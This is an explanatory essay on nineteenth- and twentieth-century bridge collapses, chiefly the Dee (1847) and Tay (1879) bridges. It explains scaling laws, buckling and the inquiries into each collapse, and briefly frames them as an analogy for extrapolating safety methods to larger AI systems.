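# Iron and steel bridge collapses caused by extrapolating past experience, and what they imply for scaling AI

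## How a bridge's loads and strength change with size

The Dee Bridge in England collapsed in 1847, the Tay Bridge in Scotland in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in Canada in 1907 and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in the United States in 1940. Experienced engineers designed these large metal bridges, using forms that had served well in earlier ones. In each case they made the bridge longer, taller or lighter than its predecessors, and an effect that had hardly mattered before helped to cause the collapse. They were extrapolating, which means using a design rule or a test result outside the range of cases that supported it. Developers of artificial intelligence do something similar when they build a system larger than any before it and rely on safety methods that they tried on smaller ones. Whether the bridges hold lessons for them depends on how the bridges failed, and explaining that requires some mechanics.

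### Loads, materials and forms

A span is the distance between two neighbouring supports of a bridge, not the length of the whole bridge. Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian at Duke University, noted in American Scientist (2004) that the Tay Bridge was the longest in the world when it was completed, although none of its many spans was longer than those other engineers of the day had built.

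The dead load is the weight of the bridge itself, including any track, roadway or ballast (the broken stone under the rails). The live load is the weight of the trains, vehicles or people that cross it. Wind also pushes the bridge sideways.

These loads stretch some parts of the bridge (tension) and squeeze others (compression). Bending does both at once. When someone stands on a plank between two chairs, the top of the plank shortens slightly and the bottom lengthens, so a crack would normally start underneath. Stress is the force in a part divided by the area of material that carries it, and a part breaks when the stress exceeds the strength of its material.

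The early railway engineers worked with cast iron, which is strong in compression, much weaker in tension, and brittle, so it snaps with hardly any stretching. Designers compensated by putting more metal where the tension was. According to *Bridge Failure Cases*, a UNC Charlotte teaching collection, the strip of iron along the tension edge of the Dee Bridge's girders was larger than the strip along the compression edge by a ratio of 16 to 3, which followed the ratio of cast iron's compressive strength to its tensile strength. Wrought iron, and later steel, are ductile, so an overloaded part stretches or sags before it breaks and may pass some of its load to neighbouring parts.

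Ductility does little to prevent buckling, in which a compressed part suddenly bends sideways at a load below the crushing strength of its material. A plastic ruler stood on end and pressed from above bows out under a push that a short piece of the same ruler would withstand. The buckling load of a slender part depends on its shape and the stiffness of its material, and hardly at all on the material's strength, so a stronger metal of the same stiffness would buckle at about the same load.

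Engineers express their margin as a factor of safety, the load that would break a part divided by the load they expect it to carry. UNC Charlotte puts the factor for the Dee Bridge at 1.5 and calls that relatively low. Engineers calculate the breaking load for a particular type of failure, so the factor applies only to that type. A column can have a factor of four against crushing and less than one against buckling, and an engineer who checked only for crushing would miss that it could buckle under its expected load.

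The four bridges had four different forms:

- A girder bridge is a beam laid across the gap, and it carries load by bending.
- A truss bridge does the work of a beam with a frame of straight bars, usually in triangles, each of which carries mainly tension or compression along its length.
- In a cantilever bridge, arms reach out from the main piers over the gap, balanced by anchor arms on the landward side, and usually hold a simple span between their tips. At Quebec two arms of 562.5 feet and a suspended span of 675 feet were to make up the 1,800 feet between the piers.
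- A suspension bridge hangs its deck from cables, which run over towers and pull on anchorages at either end.

### What happens when a beam doubles

A solid steel beam 10 metres long, half a metre deep and 20 centimetres wide, resting on a support at each end, contains one cubic metre of steel and weighs 7.8 tonnes. If every dimension is doubled, the volume becomes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cubic metres and the weight rises eightfold to 62.4 tonnes. The cross-section, which is width times depth, grows only fourfold, from 0.1 to 0.4 square metres, so the stress from the beam's own weight doubles. Engineers call this the square-cube law.

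The beam carries its weight by bending, and there the route to the answer is slightly longer. The bending effect of the weight is proportional to the weight times the length, so it rises 8 × 2 = 16 times. The resistance of the section to bending is proportional to its width times the square of its depth, and rises 2 × 4 = 8 times. The ratio is again two. In symbols, the greatest stress from the beam's own weight is

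stress = ¾ × γ × L² / d,

where γ is the weight of a unit volume of steel, L the length and d the depth. Doubling L and d together doubles the stress. Doubling L alone quadruples it, which matters because builders who lengthen a proven design do not always deepen it in proportion.

Now suppose that the same kind of train, weighing 2 tonnes per metre, covers the whole beam at every size. The stress from the train halves with each doubling, because the beam grows while the train's weight per metre stays the same. The table shows the beam through three doublings, with stresses in newtons per square millimetre. The last column gives the unloaded beam's natural frequency, the number of times a second it would swing up and down after a single push.

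| Length | Beam's weight | Stress from own weight | Stress from train | Total stress | Natural frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 7.8 t | 11.5 | 29.4 | 40.9 | 11.6 |
| 20 m | 62.4 t | 23.0 | 14.7 | 37.7 | 5.8 |
| 40 m | 499 t | 45.9 | 7.4 | 53.3 | 2.9 |
| 80 m | 3,994 t | 91.8 | 3.7 | 95.5 | 1.5 |

At 10 metres the train causes most of the stress. At 80 metres it causes about 4 per cent, and the beam's own weight causes the rest. The first doubling, shown in the second row, slightly lowers the total stress, so a builder who had tried only the two smaller beams would have some reason to think that larger ones are safer. The next doubling raises the stress. Real bridges are not solid bars, and designers spend much of their effort removing metal that carries little load, which moves the turning point to a much longer span but does not eliminate it.

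Galileo published the first clear statement of this limit in 1638, in a dialogue that opens in the arsenal of Venice. An old shipwright there has explained that a big vessel needs heavier scaffolding at its launch than a small one, or it may break under its own weight. Sagredo, one of the speakers, doubts this because triangles and circles keep their properties at any size. Salviati answers that for machines of the same material and proportions, "the larger the machine, the greater its weakness". The physicist Michael Fowler reprints the exchange in *Galileo on Scaling*.

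On the second day of *Two New Sciences*, Galileo proves that for a beam of constant thickness, the bending effect of its own weight grows as the square of its length, and that resistance to bending grows as the cube of the thickness. For beams of the same shape and material, there is therefore a largest size that can support its own weight, and any smaller beam has strength to spare. For the steel beam in the table, with a steel that breaks at 400 newtons per square millimetre, the largest size is about 350 metres long. In cast iron, with perhaps a quarter of that strength in tension, it would be a little under 100 metres. Later mechanics corrected the absolute strengths that follow from Galileo's account of how a beam breaks, but kept his proportions.

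Galileo also calculated that a round beam twice as long as the longest that can carry its own weight must be four times as thick, and so weighs 32 times as much. The biologist D'Arcy Thompson applied the principle to bridges in *On Growth and Form* (1917), stating that the larger of two geometrically similar bridges is the weaker. Thompson credited Galileo with the idea and repeated his two remedies, which are to change the proportions or to find a stronger material. Bridge builders have used both, but each makes a new bridge less like the ones whose good record justified the design.

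### Why a minor effect can take over

As a bridge gets larger, its loads and its various kinds of resistance grow at different rates. Their order of importance can therefore change, so a design that works at 50 metres may not work at 500.

Buckling is the clearest example. Suppose a column would crush at 100 tonnes and buckle at 800. Its designer can safely ignore buckling. If the column were twice as long with the same thickness, it would still crush at 100 tonnes, but its buckling load would fall to a quarter, 200 tonnes. Checking only for crushing would still give the right answer. At three times the original length, the column would buckle at about 89 tonnes, before it crushed, so checking only for crushing is now dangerous. The two shorter columns would have shown no sign of this danger under their ordinary loads. Real columns fail somewhat below both figures when the two loads are close,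 which makes the danger greater.

Thickening the column in proportion to its length helps, but not enough, because each doubling in size raises the buckling load fourfold and the column's own weight eightfold. Thompson cites a calculation by the mathematician George Greenhill that a tree's diameter must increase as the 3/2 power of its height to keep it from bending over under its own weight. A tree twice as tall therefore needs a trunk about 2.8 times as thick, whereas Galileo's horizontal beam needed four times the thickness for twice the length. Preventing buckling and preventing a beam from breaking under its own weight require different amounts of extra material, so a designer who provides for one has not necessarily provided for the other.

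Natural frequency scales differently again, halving in the table with each doubling of span, from 11.6 swings a second to 1.5. A slow swing is harmless in itself, but if something pushes in time with it, each push adds to the motion. People walk at about two steps a second. The 10-metre beam swings far too quickly for a crowd to excite it, but somewhere between 40 and 80 metres the beam's frequency matches walking pace. A strength check that treats the crowd as a still weight would not reveal this.

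Wind presses on surfaces, and as Peterson (2002) explains in discussing Galileo's scaling laws, forces on surfaces become larger relative to weight when a body shrinks. By the same reasoning, they become smaller relative to weight when it grows. An exact enlargement of a bridge that withstood steady wind pressure would therefore be harder to blow over than the original. Wind becomes decisive only if the proportions also change, for example through taller supports or a lighter and narrower deck. According to the structural engineer Sean Brady, the deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, against 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge of 1931. The Tacoma Narrows span was also 72 times its width, more than twice the ratio of the older bridge. "Size" is therefore a loose name for what changed in the four bridges. At Quebec it was largely span and the dead load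 that came with it, but in the two wind failures slenderness and lightness mattered at least as much.

### The four collapses

In 1977 Paul Sibly, who had just written a doctoral thesis on structural failures at the University of London, and his adviser Alastair Walker argued that the famous collapses shared this pattern. As Brady reports their argument, some factor that was secondary to strength or stability in the early bridges of each form became primary as the bridges got larger. The designers had provided the strength that accepted methods required, but their bridges failed through what Sibly and Walker called "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour".

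The table below sets out the four cases. Sources disagree on two of the death tolls. For the Tay, ScotlandsPeople's *Tay Bridge Disaster* gives 59 known victims, of whom searchers recovered 46, while the official inquiry estimated that 74 or 75 people had been aboard. The Courier, a Dundee newspaper, reported a recount of the evidence that supports the lower figure. It found 14 people counted twice in the ticket records and two crew members too many, which explains the difference between 75 and 59. For Quebec, Petroski's article in American Scientist gives 86 workers on the bridge and 11 survivors, so 75 died. UNC Charlotte gives 86 killed and 11 rescued, and has probably mistaken the number present for the number of dead.

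The cause of the Tay collapse is also disputed. Martin and Shiels (2026) review the arguments in *The Tay Bridge disaster of 1879* and favour wind acting on weak cross-bracing. Martin is himself a party to the debate. The rival explanation is that repeated loading had already cracked the cast-iron lugs that held the bracing to the columns.

| Bridge | Year | Form | Main span | Deaths | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
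| Dee | 1847 | Cast-iron girder with wrought-iron ties | 95 ft (29 m) | 5 | Girder buckled sideways (most likely cause) |
| Tay | 1879 | Truss on iron towers | 245 ft (75 m) | 59 known; inquiry estimated 74 or 75 aboard | Towers gave way in a gale |
| Quebec | 1907 | Steel cantilever | 1,800 ft (549 m) | 75; one account has 86 | Compressed members buckled during construction |
| Tacoma Narrows | 1940 | Steel suspension | 2,800 ft (853 m) | None | Deck twisted itself apart in a 42 mph wind |

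## The Dee Bridge, 1847: trussed cast-iron girders beyond their proven length

The Dee Bridge carried the Chester and Holyhead Railway across the river just outside Chester. Robert Stephenson, the railway's chief engineer, originally planned five brick arches, according to Pole in *Life of Robert Stephenson*, but began to doubt the foundations after piling had started. He replaced the arches with three iron spans, so each girder had to cross 98 feet (UNC Charlotte gives 95).

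Stephenson chose a type of girder he trusted. He and George Bidder had put up the first, a 60-foot span over the River Lea, in about 1839, and others followed. The Dee girders were the longest of the type, by nearly 10 feet according to Velez's *Design Complacency* (2013).

### The girder and its ties

Each span had four girders, one on either side of each of the two tracks. Each girder had an upright plate, called the web, with a horizontal strip, called a flange, along its top and bottom edges. Cast-iron beams were generally limited to about 35 feet, so the builders bolted three castings end to end to make each girder. The girders were 3 feet 9 inches deep, about one twenty-sixth of their span, and had the heavy lower flange described earlier.

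Wrought-iron tie bars ran along both sides of each girder in a chain of three long links. The middle link lay level with the girder's lower edge. The outer links sloped up to the girder's ends, where bolts held them to iron brackets. By Pole's account, these brackets stood about four feet above the top of the girder. Workers tightened the chain with screws until it pressed upwards on the castings.

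Oak joists spanned each pair of girders, with their ends resting loosely on the inner side of the lower flanges, and carried the planks and rails. Every train therefore pressed down on one side of each girder, twisting it as well as bending it.

Stephenson thought of the chain as a small suspension bridge. He told the inquest that properly tightened ties would bear the whole weight of a train, and that he relied on them more than on the cast iron. But the cables of a suspension bridge pull on anchorages in the ground, whereas these ties pulled on the ends of the girder they were supposed to help, and so squeezed it lengthwise. They also changed its bending, by an amount that depends on where they passed:

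bending left in the girder = M − H × a,

where M is the bending effect of the load at a given point, H is the horizontal pull of the ties, and a is the distance by which the ties pass below the girder's neutral axis, the level at which a bending beam neither stretches nor shortens. At mid-span the ties lay below the axis and gave some relief, but the heavy lower flange drew the axis down towards them, so a was small. Near the ends the ties were well above the axis. There a was negative, and tightening the ties increased the bending.

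Grace's Guide's *Dee Railway Bridge* calls the raised fixing a fatal mistake and says the ties added nothing to the girder's strength. That is clearly right for the ends but less clear for the middle, where most investigators thought the girder broke first.

The ties could also relieve the girder at mid-span only if the two metals acted together. Stephenson conceded in an 1859 essay, quoted by Pole, that the brittle girder might break before the ties had done half their work. Captain John Simmons of the Royal Engineers, who examined the bridge two days after the collapse, concluded that the ties were loose and were not reinforcing it at all.

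### A formula from short beams

Engineers of the 1840s calculated the strength of cast-iron girders with a formula by Eaton Hodgkinson, who had broken many trial beams in Manchester:

W = 26 × A × D / L.

W is the breaking load in tons, hung at the middle of the span. A is the area of the lower flange in square inches, and D and L are the depth and span in inches. For the Dee bridge, with D = 45 and L = 1,176, the formula gives a breaking load of almost exactly one ton per square inch of lower flange.

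Most of the beams in Hodgkinson's original tests spanned four and a half feet and were about a tenth as deep as they were long. The Dee girders were more than twenty times longer and less than half as deep relative to their length. Hodgkinson had also loaded his beams centrally. When Isambard Kingdom Brunel, engineer of the Great Western Railway, loaded eight 30-foot girders until they broke, they generally failed at lower loads than the formula predicted.

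The formula omits the upper flange because it assumes the lower one will tear first. A girder that twisted, or whose upper flange gave way, could fail at a load well below W.

Henry Robertson, engineer of the Chester and Shrewsbury line, whose trains used the bridge, calculated the girders' safe load and the load they carried for the inquest. The newspaper text that Grace's Guide reprints has several misprints, but his arithmetic can still be worked out. By the lower of two estimates, one girder would break under 56 tons at its centre. Taking a third of that as safe gave about 37 tons for a pair. An evenly spread load bends the middle of a beam as much as half that load placed at the centre, so Robertson counted the timber and track at half their weight, 9.65 tons. He counted the engine and tender as 32 tons, bringing the total to 41.65, already above the safe figure. The stone ballast laid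 on the last day added 12.5 tons, raising the total to about 54.

Against a breaking load of 112 tons for the pair, that gives a factor of safety of about 2. But Robertson had left out the girders' own weight. If each weighed 25 tons, which is plausible for castings of that size, the pair would add 25 tons at the centre and the factor would fall to 1.4. This is close to the estimate of 1.5 for the cast iron alone that Velez takes from Beckett (1984). Stephenson intended the ties to raise the factor to an acceptable level but could not calculate by how much.

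### Eight months from completion to collapse

According to Velez, a casting had cracked by the time the builders finished the first track in September 1846. Stephenson blamed a fault in the foundry, propped the girder and had a new section cast. The National Railway Museum places the trouble after the opening and attributes it to the weight of the trains, which would make it a more serious warning.

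Linked trains weighing about 90 tons then crossed the bridge as a proof load. General Charles Pasley, the government's inspector of railways, approved the bridge on 20 October and soon lost his post because of that decision. If all 90 tons were spread along one span, they bent the girders about as much as 45 tons at the centre would have.

Painters working under the bridge measured deflections of three to five inches under passing trains, although Pole writes that nothing attracted attention between the opening and the accident. Petroski (2007), in *Why Things Break*, mentions a reading of 5½ inches on a girder that later broke and was replaced. Static tests at the foundry had produced at most 2½ inches. Stephenson and his staff apparently never heard of the painters' measurements.

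On 24 May 1847 six trains crossed safely, and Stephenson looked over the bridge and saw nothing wrong. Hot cinders had recently burnt a Great Western bridge, so that afternoon he had five inches of broken stone spread over the timber deck. Pole and Velez put the stone's weight at about 18 tons, and Robertson put it at 25.

The first train to cross afterwards left Chester at about a quarter past six. On the third span the driver, Clayton, felt the rails sinking and opened the throttle. His engine reached the far side, but the carriages fell 36 feet into the river. According to the *Illustrated London News* report, reprinted by the University of Liverpool, only the outer girder of the pair had given way, breaking in two places.

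### Four explanations

Stephenson maintained that the tender had left the rails, probably because a wheel broke, and had struck the girder sideways. He argued that the bridge had carried traffic for seven months, and that in twenty years he had built more iron bridges than anyone else in the profession without losing one. Other leading engineers supported him, including Joseph Locke, who, according to Hansard's *Railway Accidents*, told the inquest that the fragments proved a side blow.

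The driver's evidence counts heavily against this, because he felt the track sink before anything struck the girder. In the newspaper account, the tender left the rails when the falling carriages broke away. Robertson told the jury that the supposed traces of a derailment, including a broken carriage wheel, rested on misinformation. A derailment also doesn't explain the large deflections or why the girder broke within hours of the ballasting.

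Simmons and James Walker, a civil engineer, investigated for the government and rejected the claim that a side blow had broken the girder. They judged that neither the cast iron nor the ties were sufficient alone, and that the bridge was strong enough only if the two shared the load equally, which was very difficult to ensure. They added that constantly repeated heavy loads weaken cast iron. The jury agreed that the girder was too weak "to bear the pressure of quick trains passing over it".

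Their explanation fits the low factor of safety but does not account for why the girder broke that evening. According to Mirli Books' *Brunel's GWR Skew Bridge at Hanwell*, the official report noted that the load with the ballast was no greater than the bridge had carried before. Robertson's figures agree. The ballast, engine and tender came to 44.5 tons at the centre, and the proof load came to about 45 tons on the assumption above. Unless the fatal load acted differently from the earlier ones, either the ties or the iron must have changed since October.

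The prevailing explanation in the late twentieth century, held by Paul Sibly and Petroski among others, was that the girder buckled sideways and twisted, which engineers call lateral-torsional buckling. If you hold a long plastic ruler on edge by one end and press straight down on the other, beyond a certain force the free end swings sideways and the ruler twists. In a girder resting on two supports, the top edge is in compression and behaves like a column lying on its side. When it bows sideways, the stretched bottom edge resists following it, so the whole girder twists.

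For the simplest case, a narrow beam in uniform bending with its ends held upright, the bending effect at which this happens is

M = (π / L) × √(B × C),

where B is the beam's stiffness against sideways bending and C its stiffness against twisting. As with a column, the strength of the iron does not appear. M falls in proportion as the span grows, while the bending effect of a given load per foot rises with the square of the span, so the margin against this kind of buckling falls with the cube. If a builder stretched the same cross-section from 60 feet to 98, the margin against ordinary breaking would fall by a factor of 2.7 and the margin against sideways buckling by 4.4. A girder with plenty to spare at 60 feet could have very little at 98, and Hodgkinson's formula would give no hint of it.

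The Dee girders were more prone to buckling because the upper flange was narrow, the joists twisted the girder, and the ties added compression. Some physical evidence supports buckling. Robertson saw metal bulging at the top of the web where the girder had parted at the centre, and Pole later found that both fractures had the form typical of an upper flange that fails in compression. These signs would also fit an upper flange that crushed. They conflict with the testimony of Thomas Jones, a publican watching from another bridge about 700 yards away, who swore that the crack opened from the bottom. Buckling also has the same timing problem, because a girder that stood under the proof load should have stood under an equal load in May unless it had lost stiffness in between.

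Fatigue, the slow growth of a crack under repeated loading, best explains why the bridge fell when it did. Colin Gagg and Peter Lewis (2004) pointed to a concave decorative moulding, with sharp corners, where the web met the lower flange. They made a scale model of the section in transparent plastic, bent one side of its lower flange as the joists had done, and viewed it in polarised light, which shows stress as coloured bands. The bands were closest together at the corners of the moulding. On their account, a crack started there and grew with each train, until the girder broke under the ballast and the 6.15 train. The foundry's tests loaded both sides of the flange equally, so they would probably have missed the weakness.

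The stresses were high enough to make this plausible. *Tay Bridge disaster revisited* (Martin and MacLeod, 2004) gives data for a modern cast iron about as strong as the Tay Bridge's. That iron survives about a million stress reversals if the stress stays below 47 per cent of its breaking strength, whereas a factor of safety of 1.5 allows peaks of 67 per cent. The comparison is rough, because full reversals are harsher than the one-way bending of a bridge.

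The plastic model shows where stress was concentrated, but not that a crack existed. Parts of the broken girder were lost in the river, and nobody can now examine the rest for the marks of slow crack growth. A crack that started at the moulding would also have had to turn, because pressing down one side of a flange tends to open a crack along the girder, and this girder broke crosswise.

These accounts can be combined, since a crack or a slack tie would make a girder easier to buckle. The evidence firmly supports a low safety margin and ineffective ties, but it does not show which part failed first. Extrapolation explains the collapse better if the girder buckled, because its extra length was then close to being the cause. If it cracked at the moulding, a shorter girder with the same detail might also have failed, though later.

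### The Royal Commission

The jury heard that more than a hundred similar bridges were in use or under construction, and declared all of them unsafe. The government asked the railway companies for details of their iron bridges, and the National Archives' *Railway Commissioners Returns and Plans of Iron Bridges* lists three volumes of replies. In August 1847 the government also appointed a Royal Commission on the use of iron in railway structures. The commission, which included Hodgkinson, reported in 1849.

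The commissioners used machines to bend cast-iron bars thousands of times. They reported that bars bent repeatedly to a third of their breaking deflection were as strong afterwards as new ones, while bars bent to half their breaking deflection broke in fewer than 900 strokes. The 900 figure applied only to this severe test, though Velez gives it as a general limit for cast iron under live load. A weight of half the breaking load, dragged slowly back and forth, did no visible harm to a sound bar in 96,000 passes, so the damage depended on how the load was applied as well as its size.

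For moving loads, the experimenters ran a weighted carriage down a ramp at Portsmouth dockyard and over a pair of nine-foot bars:

| Test on the nine-foot bars | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,120 lb at rest | 0.6 in deflection |
| 1,120 lb at 10 mph | 0.8 in deflection |
| 1,120 lb at 30 mph | 1.5 in deflection |
| Load that broke the bars at rest | 4,150 lb |
| Load that broke the bars at 30 mph | 1,778 lb |

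These results looked alarming for railways, but they did not carry over to full-sized bridges. A wheel crossing a sagging beam follows a dip and presses harder at the bottom of it, as a car does. Robert Willis and George Stokes, both of Cambridge, worked out the theory. When the effect is small, the proportional increase at mid-span is about

16 × V² × S / (g × L²),

where V is the speed, S the sag under the same load at rest, g the acceleration due to gravity and L the span. The little bars sagged a great deal for their length. At the same speed this quantity was some eighty times larger for them than for a 48-foot railway bridge at Ewell, where the commissioners measured only about a seventh more deflection at 50 miles an hour than at rest.

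For the Dee bridge, the formula gives an increase of about 4 per cent with a sag of five inches at 30 miles an hour. The formula leaves out bouncing and gives too low a figure for Ewell, but it suggests that speed alone did not break the girder, despite the jury's reference to quick trains. Petroski reports that when Simmons and Walker drove a locomotive over the surviving spans, it bent them less when moving than when standing still, although it caused noticeable vibrations.

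The commissioners recommended that the greatest load on a beam should never exceed one-sixth of the weight that would break it at the centre. They warned that trussed girders like those at the Dee required the greatest skill and caution, because the two metals expanded and stretched differently. Stephenson had already added cast-iron struts between the raised ends of the ties on his other girders of this type, and Pole records no further trouble with them. At the Dee, inclined timber props divided each 98-foot span into three.

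Brunel wanted no rules at all, and called the commission "The Commission for stopping further improvements in bridge building". In a letter of March 1848 he told the commissioners that rules would "embarrass and shackle the progress of improvement" by giving legal force to the errors of the day. He considered cast iron untrustworthy and avoided it in girders whenever he could, but he argued that founders might learn to make it sound and that no commission could foresee this. He added that incompetent engineers could follow every rule and still commit gross blunders. Stephenson also asked the commissioners to publish facts without drawing binding conclusions from them. The commissioners agreed that legislation on the forms and proportions of iron bridges would be unwise.

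Brunel's objection to detailed rules had some merit, since the Dee girders had a narrow upper flange because they followed the best available advice on proportions. A simple limit on load is harder to dismiss. The commissioners' limit, one-sixth of the 112 tons that Robertson calculated, would have been less than 19 tons, and a single engine and tender amounted to 32. It would have ruled out the Dee girders whether the danger lay in the ties, the upper flange or the moulding.

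## The Tay Bridge, 1879: side wind on light iron towers

The commissioners of 1849 had proposed a limit on the weight a cast-iron beam should carry. Thirty years later, the decisive load on the North British Railway's bridge over the Tay was wind from the side. The iron towers gave way, and the girders they supported reached the bed of the estuary almost intact.

Thomas Bouch designed the bridge, which carried a single track nearly two miles to Dundee on 85 spans. On 72 of these, trains ran on top of the girders. Ships needed 88 feet of headroom in the navigation channel, so Bouch set the 13 spans there higher and laid the track inside them, along the bottom. Eleven of these "high girders" spanned 245 feet and two spanned 227, and all were 27 feet deep. All 13 fell on 28 December 1879, while the lower spans stayed up.

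### How the wind reached the foundations

Bouch planned brick piers standing on rock, but the trial borings had misled him, and under much of the river the rock lay too deep. Albert Grothe, who managed the works, explained the new design in an 1878 article that Banerjee excerpts on the Victorian Web. Piers standing on gravel needed a wider base and a lighter top, so the builders replaced the brickwork above high water with braced cast-iron columns. Bouch also used fewer piers and longer girders, so each tower had to resist more wind.

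A brick pier resists wind mainly by its weight, which keeps the windward side pressed down, and its solid wall carries the sideways push to the foundation. An iron tower on the Tay weighed little more than 100 tons but had to support nearly 300 tons of girder, plus the train, and the sideways push had to pass through a series of small parts.

Henry Law, the engineer whom the Court of Inquiry appointed to examine the wreck, described those parts. Each tower had six columns in two triangular groups, one towards each side of the bridge. Each triangle had an 18-inch column at its outer point and two 15-inch columns on its inner side. Horizontal struts and flat wrought-iron diagonal ties braced the columns, and nothing else joined the two triangles at the top.

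The wind pushed on the train and the girders, which passed the load to the tops of columns 76 feet high. This compressed the leeward columns and tended to lift the windward ones. It also pushed each storey of the tower out of square, stretching one of the two crossed ties in each panel. The other tie bent under compression and carried no load. Each stretched tie pulled on a bolt, which pulled on a lug, a projection cast in one piece with the column. The tower's resistance to wind therefore depended on cast iron in tension, which was also the weak point of the Dee girders.

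At the base, bolts fastened the columns to only two courses of stone, each 15 inches thick. Law found that these bolts had no anchor plates and relied on cement. If the wind began to lift a windward column, little more than those two courses held it down.

Bouch had some reason to trust iron towers. His viaduct at Belah in the Pennines had taller ones and stood until the 1960s. But the Belah towers spread more widely at the base, had different joints, and were closer together, so each carried less. When Rothery, the president of the court, asked why he had changed the ties, Bouch replied that the Belah kind cost much more.

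### An estimate of the forces

The pressure of moving air rises with the square of its speed:

p = ½ × ρ × V²,

where ρ is the density of the air and V its speed. In pounds per square foot, with V in miles per hour, this is about 0.00256 × V². The force on an object is p times its area times a coefficient for its shape, because air also sucks at the sheltered side and swirls around edges. A wind of 68 mph has a bare pressure of about 12 pounds per square foot, but on an open girder the effective pressure can be twice that.

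Law calculated that an effective wind pressure of 20 pounds per square foot, with a train on the bridge, would push the top of a tower sideways with a force of about 37 tons (British tons of 2,240 pounds). He applied the full pressure to the whole face of the windward girder, half of it to the upper part of the leeward girder, and five-sixths of it to the train, which the windward girder partly sheltered.

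Within one storey, six ties resisted this push. Two ran between the triangles, directly across the bridge. The other four connected the outer columns to the inner ones at an angle to the wind, and by Law's reckoning only 1/2.73 of their pull acted against it. Suppose that the two inner ties sloped at 45 degrees, so that 0.71 of their pull was useful, and that all six ties had the same tension T. Then the sideways force F is

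F = (2 × 0.71 + 4 / 2.73) × T ≈ 2.9 × T.

If the four outer ties were slack, the inner pair would carry the whole load, and F would be only about 1.4 × T. The table gives the tension in each working tie, in tons.

| Wind pressure (lb/sq ft) | Sideways force on tower | Tension, all six ties tight | Tension, outer four slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.5 | 6 | 13 |
| 15 | 28 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 37 | 13 | 26 |
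| 30 | 56 | 19 | 39 |

Lugs tested for the inquiry broke at about 22 tons on average. On these figures, a tower would withstand a wind pressure of about 34 pounds per square foot with every tie tight, and about 17 with the outer ties slack. Real ties did not share the load exactly as either case assumes. William Pole, who had written on Stephenson's bridges, and Allan Stewart, who had helped Bouch with the Tay calculations, made an estimate for the inquiry. The Open University's *5.12 Pole and Stewart report* converts it to about 22.5 tons in a tie at a wind pressure of 30 pounds per square foot with a train on the bridge. That is slightly above the 19 tons in the table and almost equal to the average strength of the tested lugs.

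### The advice Bouch received about wind

In October 1869 Bouch wrote to Colonel William Yolland, a railway inspector at the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for railway safety. He asked whether he needed to allow for wind on open lattice girders of up to 200 feet. Yolland replied that the Board did not take wind into account for such spans. Both letters appear in *Court of Inquiry Findings*, on Tom Martin's Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages.

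The high girders were to be 200 feet long at that time, and Bouch later lengthened most of them to 245. This was plainly extrapolation, but the extra length raised the wind force on each tower by less than a quarter, which the usual factor of safety of four would have covered. A more serious problem was that Yolland's answer concerned girders, while it was Bouch's towers that needed the allowance. By Law's dimensions, the outline of a high girder 245 feet long enclosed about 2.8 times the area of a neighbouring 145-foot girder's, which was only 16½ feet deep.

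The wind pressure that Bouch said had guided him came from advice on another bridge. In 1873 George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, advised on a suspension bridge with a 1,600-foot span that Bouch was planning over the Forth. Airy thought that gusts might reach 40 pounds per square foot in places, but that 10 pounds was a reasonable average over the whole span. A narrow gust hits only part of a very long span, so the average falls as the span grows. At the Tay, a gust a few hundred feet wide could cover an entire span. Airy told the inquiry that his advice had applied only to the Forth design and that 40 pounds could act on a whole span of the Tay Bridge. Bouch had applied a figure that was reasonable for a very large span to smaller ones, where it was too low.

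Bouch had used higher wind pressures before. According to *Tom Martin's Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages*, he used 30 pounds in an 1866 design for the Forth. *Wind Theory*, on the same site, gives 20 pounds for an early version of the Tay Bridge. Stewart believed that the finished design still allowed for 20 with the usual margin. Bouch told the court that he and Stewart had discussed 20 but that, after Airy's report, he had assumed 10 and made no special allowance. At 10 pounds the windward columns would not lift and the ties would carry little load, so his calculations gave him no reason to worry about the lugs or the holding-down bolts.

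British engineers had no agreed figure for wind pressure. French and American engineers used 40 to 50 pounds per square foot or more. William Rankine's textbook gave 55 as the highest pressure seen in Britain, but Pole doubted that any bridge designer took notice of it. Benjamin Baker, who later helped design the Forth Bridge, said he would use 28 with a safety margin. The Board of Trade adopted a national rule only after the collapse.

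### The Court of Inquiry

The court assembled in Dundee within five days. Henry Rothery, a lawyer and the Commissioner of Wrecks, presided. The other members were Yolland and William Barlow, the president of the Institution of Civil Engineers.

The most useful evidence came from David Kirkaldy, who ran a commercial testing laboratory in London and pulled apart five complete assemblies of tie, bolt and lug. Their design strength, based on the bars, was 32.5 tons, but all five broke at the lug, under loads of 20.5 to 25.1 tons (22.2 on average). Ties tested without lugs failed around the bolt holes at an average of 25.6 tons, so stronger lugs would have helped only slightly.

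The shape of the bolt holes explains much of the lugs' weakness. The foundry had cast the holes with a taper and nobody had drilled them parallel, so the bolt pressed against one edge instead of the full thickness of the lug. The lug therefore had to bend as well as stretch. Martin and MacLeod express the greatest stress as

stress = (P / A) × (1 + 6e / c),

where P is the pull on the lug, A its area at the weakest section, c its thickness and e the distance by which the pull misses its centre. They calculate that parallel holes would have given a strength of 59 tons. An off-centre distance of 28 per cent of the thickness is enough to reduce this to about 22, and they think the taper could easily have produced it.

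Witnesses from the foundry said that workers filled holes in the castings with "Beaumont egg", a paste of beeswax, rosin, iron filings and lampblack that looked like metal when rubbed. They said workers also repaired some faulty lugs by "burning on" fresh iron. Law found uneven column walls, filled blowholes, and bolts an eighth of an inch too small for their holes. How much the bad castings contributed to the collapse is uncertain. The Open University's *5.13 Conclusion of the BoT enquiry* notes that many of the alleged faults do not appear in the surviving photographs. The tapered holes, by contrast, occurred throughout the bracing.

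The court also heard that the ties had worked loose. Workers tightened each tie by driving wedges, called cotters, through slots in the iron. Law calculated that one of the bearing surfaces in this joint had about a fifth of the area it needed, so a modest pull could crush it and leave the tie slack. In October 1878, less than five months after the bridge opened, Henry Noble, a bricklayer whom Bouch employed to inspect it, heard ties chattering as a train passed. He hammered iron packing strips, about 150 by Law's estimate, into the loose joints and did not tell Bouch. The strips stopped the noise, but the court thought they might have fixed the towers in a distorted position.

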